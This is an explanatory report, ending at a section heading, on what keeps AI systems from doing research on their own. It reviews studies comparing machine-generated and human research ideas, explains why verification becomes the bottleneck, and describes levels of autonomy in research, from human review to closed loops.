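# What Keeps AI Systems from Doing Research on Their Own: Generating Ideas, Selecting Them, and Executing and Verifying the Work

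## What does research without human help require?

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do scientific work that people would otherwise do, such as finding questions, running experiments, analysing data and writing up the findings. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, traces this ambition to the beginnings of AI and points to earlier systems that inferred natural laws or cycled by themselves between hypothesis and experiment. Large language models, which arrived in the 2020s, learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose and computer code. A single system built around such a model can attempt every step of a project. Lu, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, present a well-known example, The AI Scientist, which produces research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments,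 plots the data, writes the manuscript and reviews its own paper.

Takagi's working definition of research is an attempt to produce new knowledge for some society, where "new" means new to people. A system that goes through all the steps but only works out something already in the textbooks has not produced new knowledge in this sense, even if it has learned a lot. In the same paper, "autonomous" means functioning without human intervention, prior design or preparation, and a system is more autonomous the less people have to do.

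Following one project from start to finish is the easiest way to see what a system must be able to do to carry out research without human help. Machine learning is a convenient example because its experiments run on computers and require no manual lab work.

### One small project, from question to checked result

Suppose a research group has a small language model that learned from web pages and does badly at school arithmetic problems. The group wonders whether a change to the training data would help. (The project and its numbers are invented.)

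Somebody first has to think of changes to try. The group could delete the many near-identical copies of pages that any large collection of web text contains. It could add more mathematics, put the easy pages before the hard ones, or rewrite the messy pages in cleaner English. This step is called idea generation, which means proposing questions, hypotheses or methods to investigate. Adding more ideas to the list takes almost no effort.

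The group has four ideas but only enough computer time to test one. Training a model involves a good deal of chance, since the starting values and the order of the pages are random, so a single run is weak evidence. The group decides that a fair test takes six runs, three on the old data and three on the new, which would use all its computer time. Idea selection means deciding, before anyone knows the results, which ideas or experiments deserve time and compute (the field's word for computer processing power). The group might reason that deleting copies takes little work and that even a failure would be informative. It might be wrong about that, and it won't learn whether the three ideas it dropped would have worked.

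Execution is the work of getting from a plan to a finished result. Here, someone writes a program to find the copies and decides how similar two pages must be to count as the same. Deleting pages leaves less text, so a model that reads the new collection once gets less training than the model it is compared with. Someone has to notice this and change the comparison so that both read the same amount. Someone also has to restart a run that crashes overnight. Execution is independent when a system does all of this without a human correcting it along the way. The unequal amount of text is a good test case because code with that flaw still runs and produces a number, so the system has to catch the mistake without an error message.

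The three models trained on the old data score 61.0, 62.4 and 60.6 per cent on the arithmetic test, an average of 61.3. The three trained on the new data score 62.9, 61.8 and 63.1, an average of 62.6. The next step is to decide whether this difference shows that deleting copies helps.

Deleting the copies may have helped. The averages differ by 1.3 points, but the best model trained with the copies beat the worst one trained without them, and with three runs on each side a gap of that size could easily be luck. Someone should also confirm that the program deleted what it was meant to delete, and that none of the test questions were in the training text with their answers. The claim has to be narrow too. Six runs of one small model might support "deleting copies helped this model on this test", but they are far too little evidence for "deleting copies makes language models better at mathematics".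 Finally, someone has to search the literature. The project's novelty is in serious doubt because removing duplicates is a familiar technique, so anything new would have to be a narrower finding.

Those checks make up verification, which means establishing that a claim is correct, new, and supported by the reported evidence. Many researchers consider it the hardest of the four tasks to automate.

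In practice, the order is less tidy. If the group wants more runs to settle whether the 1.3 points are real, it has to find the computer time, which means selecting again and perhaps taking time from the next idea. Takagi describes a single research process as containing countless questions, hypotheses and verifications. A system working alone would face the four tasks repeatedly, often in the same afternoon.

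### Agents, scaffolds, benchmarks and ground truth

If an AI system ran this project, it would be a research agent, meaning a language model with tools and instructions that chooses its own next steps in a research task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, acting, observing the result and acting again, rather than answering one prompt and stopping. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. In the example, the scaffold would let the model open files, start training runs, read the scores and keep notes on what it had already tried, and it would contain a rule for when to stop. Success depends on both the model and the scaffold, because even a capable model may well repeat an earlier experiment if the scaffold loses its notes.

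The arithmetic test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method used to compare systems. Benchmarks can also test research agents. For example, we could give ten agents the same small model and six runs, then rank them by the arithmetic score each one reaches.

Both kinds of benchmark need ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or a trusted measurement against which to score a result. The arithmetic test has an answer key that shows whether the model got question 14 right, but no key exists for whether deleting copies helps, because that is what the project is trying to find out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction along this line, between narrow tasks where anyone can easily verify success and open-ended research, where success is often not immediately clear and the researcher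 may have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Not everyone cuts research into these four pieces, and the same word can mean different things in different papers.

Takagi divides research into constructing a question, generating a hypothesis and verifying the hypothesis. Experiments come under verification, so writing the deletion program, training the six models and checking whether 1.3 points is luck would all be one task. Other authors combine tasks at the start of the process. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a paper into eight stages, from the first idea to the posters and videos. Its "idea generation" stage merges generation with selection, because it includes evaluating hypotheses as well as producing them.

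Two-part divisions are common too. *AutoResearch* (2026) splits autonomous research into idea generation and idea execution, and includes independent verification in execution. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, fifteen of whom separated coming up with research ideas from executing them. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, preferred to distinguish experiment implementation from experiment selection, or more generally "research taste".

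Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. Idea selection is one part of it. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, uses "taste and judgment" broadly to include picking out the problems that matter, deciding whether to believe a result, and seeing when a line of work is going nowhere. Deciding which results to trust is also a large part of verification, as described above. A claim that AI systems "lack taste" could therefore mean that they pick the wrong idea from the list of four or that they believe the 1.3-point result too readily, and those two faults would need quite different remedies.

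The term "validation" is even more ambiguous. Two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said the bottleneck in ideation was "validation", by which they meant telling good ideas from bad ones before running an experiment. Kong and colleagues use the word for the phase of peer review and rebuttal, after the paper has been written.

This report treats generating ideas, selecting them, executing the work, and verifying it as separate tasks, mainly because they happen at different times. Selection happens while the answer is still unknown, and verification happens once there is a result to inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a hypothesis is a claim about something nobody knows yet, so nobody can check whether it is correct when it is proposed. Instead, a human or a language model rates how new and plausible the idea looks. A highly rated idea can turn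 out to be false, or true but already published. The report also separates execution from verification because a system can finish every run on schedule and still draw a conclusion that its own data do not support.

### What makes a task a bottleneck

Suppose AI systems become very fast at some of the four tasks while people go on doing the rest at the old pace. How much faster does the whole project go? Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

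speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated work, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. If the project originally took one unit of time, the unaccelerated part still takes 1 − *p* and the accelerated part now takes *p* / *s*. The overall speedup is 1 divided by the sum of these two times.

A project might take 100 days, 10 of which go to checking the results. If AI systems make the other 90 days of work a hundred times faster and people still do the checking, then *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 100. The 90 days shrink to 0.9 of a day and checking still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9. Checking now takes more than nine-tenths of the project's time, up from one-tenth.

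A task can become a bottleneck in this sense without becoming harder or slower. The table shows what further changes to the same project would do.

| Speed of the other 90 days of work | Days of checking | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| 100 times faster | 5 | 5.9 | 16.9 |
| 100 times faster | 20 | 20.9 | 4.8 |

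Making the fast part another ten times faster would barely help. Even if it took no time, the 10 days of checking would remain, so the overall speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Halving the checking time, however, would nearly double the overall speed.

The last row concerns the formula's assumption that the amount of slow work is fixed. Faster production could easily add to that work if agents produce more code and results and someone has to read them all. Anthropic, for example, says that human code review became a new bottleneck as the company pushed more code around the organisation. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, if people check early results while later experiments are still running.

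Kirgis and colleagues apply the law to AI research as a whole: if many bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would bring only a small speed-up overall. The size of the overall speed-up depends on *p*. If the accelerated parts took up half the original time, the project would finish just under twice as fast, but if they took up nine-tenths, it would finish about nine times as fast, which is a large gain. An argument from Amdahl's law therefore depends on an accurate estimate of how researchers' time divides up, which is much harder to get than the arithmetic is to do.

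### Assistance, automation and working alone

In all of those sums, people still do the slow part. Without human help, if the system can't check the results itself, the project takes 0.9 of a day instead of 10.9 days and produces a claim that nobody should rely on.

The phrase "AI does research" often covers three different situations. In the first, the system assists a researcher. It writes the deletion program on request, and the researcher reads the code and makes every decision. In the second, the system automates a task, such as when the researcher tells it to "train these six models and report the scores" and it does so. In the third, the system conducts the research alone, from finding a question worth asking to deciding whether the answer holds up. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected a similar progression, from tools that speed people up, to systems that handle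 sub-tasks while people control the overall direction, to systems that run complete research cycles independently.

An AI system can work for hours unsupervised and still have little autonomy if a person made the main decisions before it began. Anthropic describes its employees' careers in terms of how much they decide for themselves. Juniors carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An agent that is superb at specified tasks could still be useless at choosing problems.

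Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to measure such differences. It lists over sixty AI research and development tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a newspaper report on Anthropic's use of the scale, explains several of the levels. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, full autonomy, the system would identify a problem, determine what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

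Level 4 is called "leads", which overstates the model's independence. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, quotes the company's explanation that the model can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. Someone had already chosen the problem when the prompt was written, and a supervisor who can reject the result does at least part of the verification.

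Chen and colleagues ask who validates the outcome at the end of the process. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, routine evaluation relies on an automatic signal such as a test score, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. The arithmetic project could run in any of these ways with the same model and scaffold, but only the closed loop would count as research without human help.

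The closed loop is demanding because errors carry forward. If a system handles each of the four tasks properly 90 per cent of the time, its failures are independent, and no later step catches an earlier mistake, it will get through all four properly about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and good verification would catch some earlier mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A person who steps in even once, to point out that the two models processed different amounts of text, may save a project that the system alone would have finished with a wrong result.

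Takagi's standard of no prior design or preparation would, if taken literally, disqualify nearly all agents, because people wrote their scaffolds. A workable standard has to be looser, but it must count the help people give before the run as well as during it. If an agent works for a week without help on a question and a scoring method that people chose, it has shown that it can execute the work, but this is little evidence that it could have found the question itself.

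## Can AI systems come up with new and good research ideas?

Researchers measure idea generation by asking experts to score proposals one at a time, or by collecting many proposals from one source and measuring how much they differ from each other and from human work.

A system's ideas can score well even when they are nearly all the same. Suppose the group with the small arithmetic model asks a system for twenty ideas, and all twenty combine the same two known methods for cleaning web text. If twenty experts each rate a different one, the average might be about 7 out of 10, because near-copies of a good idea don't lower the average. But the group has in effect received one idea, and it has nothing else to try if that idea fails.

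Repeating ideas is a bigger problem for an AI system that works alone, because it has to come up with each new project itself. A person who wants a suggestion can take one good idea out of twenty and ignore the rest.

### Machine ideas against expert ideas

Some early studies asked people to rate AI ideas without including human ideas for comparison. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 researchers gave 4,451 ratings to personalised AI suggestions, on a scale from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The mean was 2.4 and the most common rating was 1, but the same researchers might have rated their colleagues' suggestions just as low.

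Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made the missing comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. Seventy-nine reviewed ideas, including 24 of the writers, who did not review their own. Every idea was about prompting, or changing a language model's instructions to get better results, and addressed one of seven topics such as mathematics, coding or factual accuracy.

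The machine ideas came from an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, the agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then ranked the rest in a tournament, in which the model repeatedly judged which of two proposals was better.

Reviewers can easily end up scoring a fashionable topic or a confident tone instead of the idea. To prevent this, Si and colleagues had an AI agent generate an idea on the same topic as each human one, and gave the people and the agent the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and one of the authors checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten machine ideas from the human ones were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

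The reviewers wrote 298 reviews. Their average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were as follows.

| | Human ideas | Agent's top-ranked ideas | Agent's ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The agent's lead on novelty was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its lead on excitement was significant in two of those three analyses. The other differences between the agent's top-ranked ideas and the human ones could easily be due to chance.

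This was a strong result for its time, but it has important qualifications. The experts were probably not offering their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the reviewers of each idea were split into two halves, the halves agreed on the best and worst quarters of the ideas 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same calculation for papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference gives 71.9 per cent.

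An idea can also get a high novelty score without being novel in Takagi's sense, which requires that it be new to people in general. Some reviewers did check for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a method was not novel, but a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant paper will score an old idea as new. High scores for a proposal don't guarantee a good project either. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had experts carry out both AI and human ideas, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

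The same experiment also shows that ideas can score well even when the system producing them often repeats itself. To find duplicates, the researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, and counted anything above 0.8 as a duplicate. Removing duplicates left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic, even though the agent had been given the titles of all its earlier ideas and told to avoid repeating them. As the agent generated more ideas, the share of new ones in each batch kept falling and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off, so running it for longer would have added very little. The reviewers saw only ideas from the top of the filtered list, so their scores couldn't reflect this repetition.

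### Scientists rate ideas about their own papers

Prompting research is a small and unusual field. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, looked at biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences instead. They started with 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They left out the main preprint server for computer science and physics, partly because its papers are so common in the text that models learn from.

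For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle that the authors set out to solve and its background. One puzzle is why poor borrowers repay small loans more reliably when they borrow as a group, with each member liable for the others, than when similar people borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the human hypothesis, then had 26 models propose their own hypotheses.

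The researchers invited 112,101 authors to judge the results. Of these, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings in the analysis. Each scientist received five machine-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. They rated each one from 1 to 9 for how novel it was, how feasible it would be to test and how likely it was to be true. They also rated how willing they would be to adopt it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the invited authors supplied ratings. Those who did resembled the rest in career length, publications, citations and past use of AI, but may have differed in their attitude to it.

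Average ratings fell around the middle of the scale in every field and were lowest in the social sciences. It is hard to say whether these ratings are good or bad, because the scientists didn't rate any human ideas for comparison. The researchers also picked hypotheses for each set of five that were unlike one another, so the ratings don't measure what a scientist would get by asking one model five times.

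Scientists were also more willing to adopt a hypothesis the more it resembled their own. They rated such hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A one-point rise in perceived probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, while a one-point rise in novelty raised it by only 0.12. Experts' willingness to pursue an AI system's idea therefore depends partly on how closely it matches what they already think.

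Bao and colleagues then looked at how varied the hypotheses were. Nineteen of the 26 models answered directly, without first writing out long intermediate steps as "reasoning" models do. For any given paper, hypotheses from these nineteen were more alike than those from any other group, even though the models came from many companies. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, but the data supported no firm conclusion about whether they varied as much as people's.

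The models almost never proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect or no difference, for example that group liability has no effect on repayment once we account for who joins the groups. Scientists don't propose these often, but every model proposed them even less often, including two systems that could search the web. The paper attributes this to a lack of training examples, because journals rarely publish null results and scientists rarely write them up. A user could presumably just ask for null hypotheses, so this finding is about what models propose unprompted. That still matters for a system that works without people, because it will investigate what it proposes unprompted.

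Many idea-generating systems use a language model to rate ideas in place of expensive experts. The 25,139 ratings allowed a large-scale test of such model judges. Three model judges used the same instructions and scales as the scientists, but their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The judges rated most ideas middling to good and rarely used the ends of the scale.

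Part of the problem is that experts disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a fairly small model trained on the scientists' own ratings picked the idea that a biologist had rated more novel 69 per cent of the time. Expert opinion therefore has some pattern that untrained judges miss. A system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those its own judge rates highest is filtering them poorly.

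### How the range of machine ideas compares with human research

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They combined five models with five frameworks for generating ideas, one of them from The AI Scientist. Each run began with five related papers, and all but the simplest framework could search for more. The instructions in every framework called for novel ideas, and those in Agent Laboratory called for ideas that were "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

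They measured breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the machine ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a modest gap of 7.5 per cent. The machine ideas were narrower in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics as the exception.

The machine ideas were also closer to the papers they started from. Their average distance from the five starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison is not entirely fair, because many of those human papers probably didn't start from any of the five. Researchers often cite a paper for one technique or in passing.

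Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from the existing literature as the human papers were, with a distance of 0.382, but they had the smallest breadth of any framework, at 0.541. The model was told to be unlike anything before it, which may well have pushed its ideas away from the literature, but apparently in similar directions.

The AI-generated ideas were novel mostly in their methods. About 90 per cent used a method absent from the five starting papers, while only 10.5 per cent asked a new research question. The second figure would be more informative alongside the same count for human papers, since plenty of good human work also applies a new method to an old question.

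*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) examined what kinds of ideas models tend to propose. The researchers took 11,683 published papers, mostly recent, from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked them to propose a new project. Another model then classified all the ideas, human and machine, by motivation and method, with seven types of each. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a trial set of 150 papers.

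The machine ideas were most often "bridges", projects motivated by the claim that two lines of work are disconnected and should be connected. Bridges made up 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and between 47.1 and 64.2 per cent of the machine ideas, depending on the model. In one-sentence summaries of the ideas, "integrate" was the main verb for 34 per cent of the ideas from two of the models and 2.4 per cent of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as those models to "replace" some part of an existing method.

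To measure the overall difference, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here *p*(c) is the share of human ideas of type c and *q*(c) is the share of machine ideas of that type. The distance is the fraction of machine ideas that would have to change type for the two distributions to match. For the types of motivation, it ranged from 0.348 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.521 for GPT-OSS-120B. Nearly all of it comes from the machines' excess of bridge ideas. For example, bridges made up 49.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's ideas and 12.1 per cent of human ideas, and this difference accounts for 0.376 of the model's distance of 0.382.

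Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were good individually but skewed as a collection. The model that labelled the ideas also scored them for how precisely they identified an obstacle and how generic they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the human papers on both, but 35 per cent of its ideas would have needed a different type of motivation to match the mix in the human papers.

There are two objections to this comparison. The first is that the instructions told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages them to connect the papers, whereas the human authors had years of failed experiments and conversations to draw on. Other wordings of the instructions produced the same preference, but the task itself stayed the same. The second is that the 11,683 papers represent thousands of research groups, and any single researcher would look narrow beside them. That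 could explain the result for one model, but it is less convincing for nine models that all lean the same way. Using several models also does not provide independent sources of ideas, since when Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same earlier works, their ideas resembled each other (0.83 in cosine similarity) more than either model's ideas resembled the human one (0.72 and 0.78).

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning makes AI-generated ideas more varied. Bao and colleagues found a wider spread of ideas among reasoning models, while Chen and colleagues found that switching on the "thinking" mode made ideas narrower. It raised the share of bridge ideas, which take the form "connect X with Y", from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 per cent in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Switching thinking on and off in the same model is the cleaner test, because different models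 differ in many other ways, but it covered only two models. Both findings could easily be true, because the two teams measured different things. A set of ideas can cover more subjects, and so have more widely spread embeddings, even as more of the ideas take the bridge form.

### Comparing proposals with the papers that came next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written research proposals with the papers that researchers later published. Six models searched literature frozen at the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The researchers' papers were from the same areas and came out between January and August 2026.

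Citation matching measures whether proposals draw on the same literature as human papers. The similarity between a proposal and a paper is the number of works both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Each document's score is its highest similarity to any document in the other group. The final score is high only if the proposals resemble human papers and the human papers also have counterparts among the proposals.

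Idea matching splits each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model then judges which of these parts match between a human paper and one of the proposals most similar to it. Rarer matches count for more, so a shared research plan scores higher than a shared type of contribution.

The study also scored the 2026 papers against each other to find the human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26 per cent of that level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. No model reached half the human level in any area, whatever instructions it was given.

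These percentages are easy to misread because the human level is itself low. In the field of machine-learning systems, the human papers scored only 13.6 per cent on idea matching against one another. Researchers in the same field mostly work on different things, and the models scored well below that human level. Writing more proposals helped very little. Expanding some of the collections from 300 proposals to the number of human papers in the area, up to 17 times as many, raised the scores slowly until they levelled off.

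The proposals matched human papers on the problem far more often than on how to solve it. For example, some language models are made up of many sub-networks, or "experts", only a few of which are active at a time, and loading experts from slow memory causes delays. In a human paper from 2026, the researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses experts so that it would favour recently used ones. Qwen3.8-27B proposed reducing the same delay by predicting which experts would come next and loading them early, without changing the model. The judge counted this as the same problem with a different approach.

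*IdeaTaste* also suggests that AI systems' ideas are narrow partly because of the instructions they are given. On the benchmark's measure of how varied a collection of ideas is, K2 Horizon, a model from September 2026, scored 48.6 per cent in the field of machine-learning systems when it was given only the general area. When software assigned each run a topic, it scored 82.8 per cent, close to the human papers' 85.0. The comparison with human papers somewhat favours the model, because 300 proposals have more room to differ than 5,188 papers do. Still, the improvement is large, and no person has to think of the topics one by one. Assigning topics had almost no effect on idea matching, which went from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent.

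### Do newer models have better ideas?

The studies cover models from 2024 to September 2026, but none of them tested the strongest models available by that autumn.

| Study | Models that wrote the ideas | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only one model tested |
| Bao and colleagues | 26 models, up to o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning models had a wider spread |
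| Tang and Yang | GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-35B, Hermes-4-14B, Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.4 had the smallest breadth, but its ideas lay near the most cited human papers |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, and two models each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families | In all three families, the larger model was further from the human mix of motivations |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, K2 Horizon | The two models from 2025 matched more human ideas, but reviewers preferred most of the newer ones |

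Newer and larger models seem to write better individual proposals, but there is no sign that the range of their ideas widens on its own. For example, in one study, GPT-5.4 was the only model whose ideas were close to human papers with as many citations as the later human work. This is weak evidence of quality, because the citations of neighbouring papers predict a paper's own citations only slightly (a correlation of 0.155). GPT-5.4's ideas were also more similar to each other than those of any other model.

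*IdeaTaste* found that models trained before 2026 reached about 26 per cent of the human level on idea matching, while newer models reached 14 per cent, even though the newer ones may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 49.5 overall. Llama 4 Scout, which matched the most human ideas of any model, averaged 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but averaged 46.9, and it scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

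### Is a proposal worse because nobody else had it?

If matching papers measured quality, those two models would rank in the opposite order. Llama 4 Scout may have matched more papers simply because its proposals were vague, since a broadly stated problem will match many papers.

Scoring machine proposals by how closely they match published papers gives no credit to an idea that no research group would have pursued, even though that idea might be the most valuable. A system that matched the 2026 papers perfectly would only propose what researchers were about to do anyway. Published papers are also a filtered sample of human ideas, because people tend to abandon projects that fail, whereas the machine proposals had not been tested.

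Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas. Their reviewers read 96 proposals, half of which had a human counterpart, and rated each one's expected success out of 100. The matched proposals scored 54.2 and the unmatched ones 46.6, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker.

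The evidence for that is thin. Each group had only 48 proposals, and their overall ratings were almost level, at 39.2 and 37.9. Reviewers labelled the machine proposals as AI-generated in 86 per cent of reviews, so the blinding largely failed, and some reviewers may have marked those proposals down for that reason. "Expected success" is also a forecast by people from the same research community, and the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed judged ideas like their own more likely to be true. Reviewers with the same tendency would give an unfamiliar approach a lower rating whether or not it worked.

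The review is better evidence about the typical machine proposal than about the best ones. The reviewers thought the typical proposal was 20 points less likely to succeed than a published paper, but a few of the 90,000 ideas could still be excellent. A system that works alone would need some way to find them.

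## Can AI systems tell which ideas are worth pursuing?

To do research without people, an AI system has to pick out its few good ideas before anyone has tested them. AI companies seem to have left this decision to people. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites an early 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

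To measure how well a system chooses, researchers need something to compare its choices with. Suppose the group with the small arithmetic model asks a system which of the group's four ideas to test. The group could ask experienced colleagues which they prefer and see whether the system agrees. The group could also wait until other people had published all four ideas and see which paper was cited most. Or it could test all four and see which one raised the arithmetic score.

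Expert preference and citations are both imperfect measures of whether an idea is worth pursuing. Expert preference is quick to collect, but the experts don't know how the ideas will turn out. Citations show what other researchers found useful, but they also depend on who wrote the paper, and an abandoned idea never gets any.

Test results are closest to what the group wants to know. Getting them takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the rejected ideas too. A careless programmer or an unlucky run can also make a good idea look bad. Another problem is that a system can score well by making dull choices. If deleting copies is almost certain to gain half a point, a system that picks it will look like a good forecaster, even though the group learns very little.

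### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. In a follow-up study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out both AI and human ideas. The aim was to measure the ideation-execution gap, the fall in an idea's rating between the proposal and the finished study.

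Sixty-six researchers signed up and 43 finished. The organisers gave each of them a random idea from their preferred topics, without revealing whether a person or an AI system had written it. Nineteen people got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, 113 for the human ideas and 94 for the AI ones.

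Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the average scores they gave, out of 10, with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

| | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas when finished | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
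| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell for both groups, perhaps because reviewers are stricter with a finished paper than with a plan. On the other three measures, scores for the human ideas barely changed. Scores for the AI ideas fell by between one and two points on all four measures, a significantly larger drop than for the human ideas on each one.

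The study suggests that the AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better in the end. When each of the 43 projects is counted once, the differences between the finished human and AI projects could be due to chance. The human ideas lead significantly on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score only if all 181 reviews are treated as separate data points, and reviews of the same project aren't independent.

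Luck could explain a little of the fall. The AI ideas in this study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average for AI ideas in the earlier experiment was about 5.5. If some of those high scores were flukes, new reviewers would tend to give lower ones. That might bring the average back to about 5.5, but it fell to 4.13.

Some AI ideas lost a selling point when researchers carried them out. Six called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One proposal had excited a reviewer because it promised an analysis with native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that this was missing. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

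The larger cause seems to be that proposal reviewers have to imagine the results. Many of them assumed the method would work, or said their score depended on whether it did. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had only been compared with weak competitors.

The most important result for idea selection is that the early scores correlated only weakly with the later ones in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that experts first rated more exciting tended to be rated somewhat less exciting than the others once finished. Choosing among these 24 ideas by the experts' initial excitement would probably have worked worse than choosing at random.

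The ideas were all about prompting, and they came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more than two years old by late 2026. A current model might well produce ideas that hold up better, but that wouldn't make it any easier for a reviewer to predict an experiment's results.

### Do models agree with experienced researchers?

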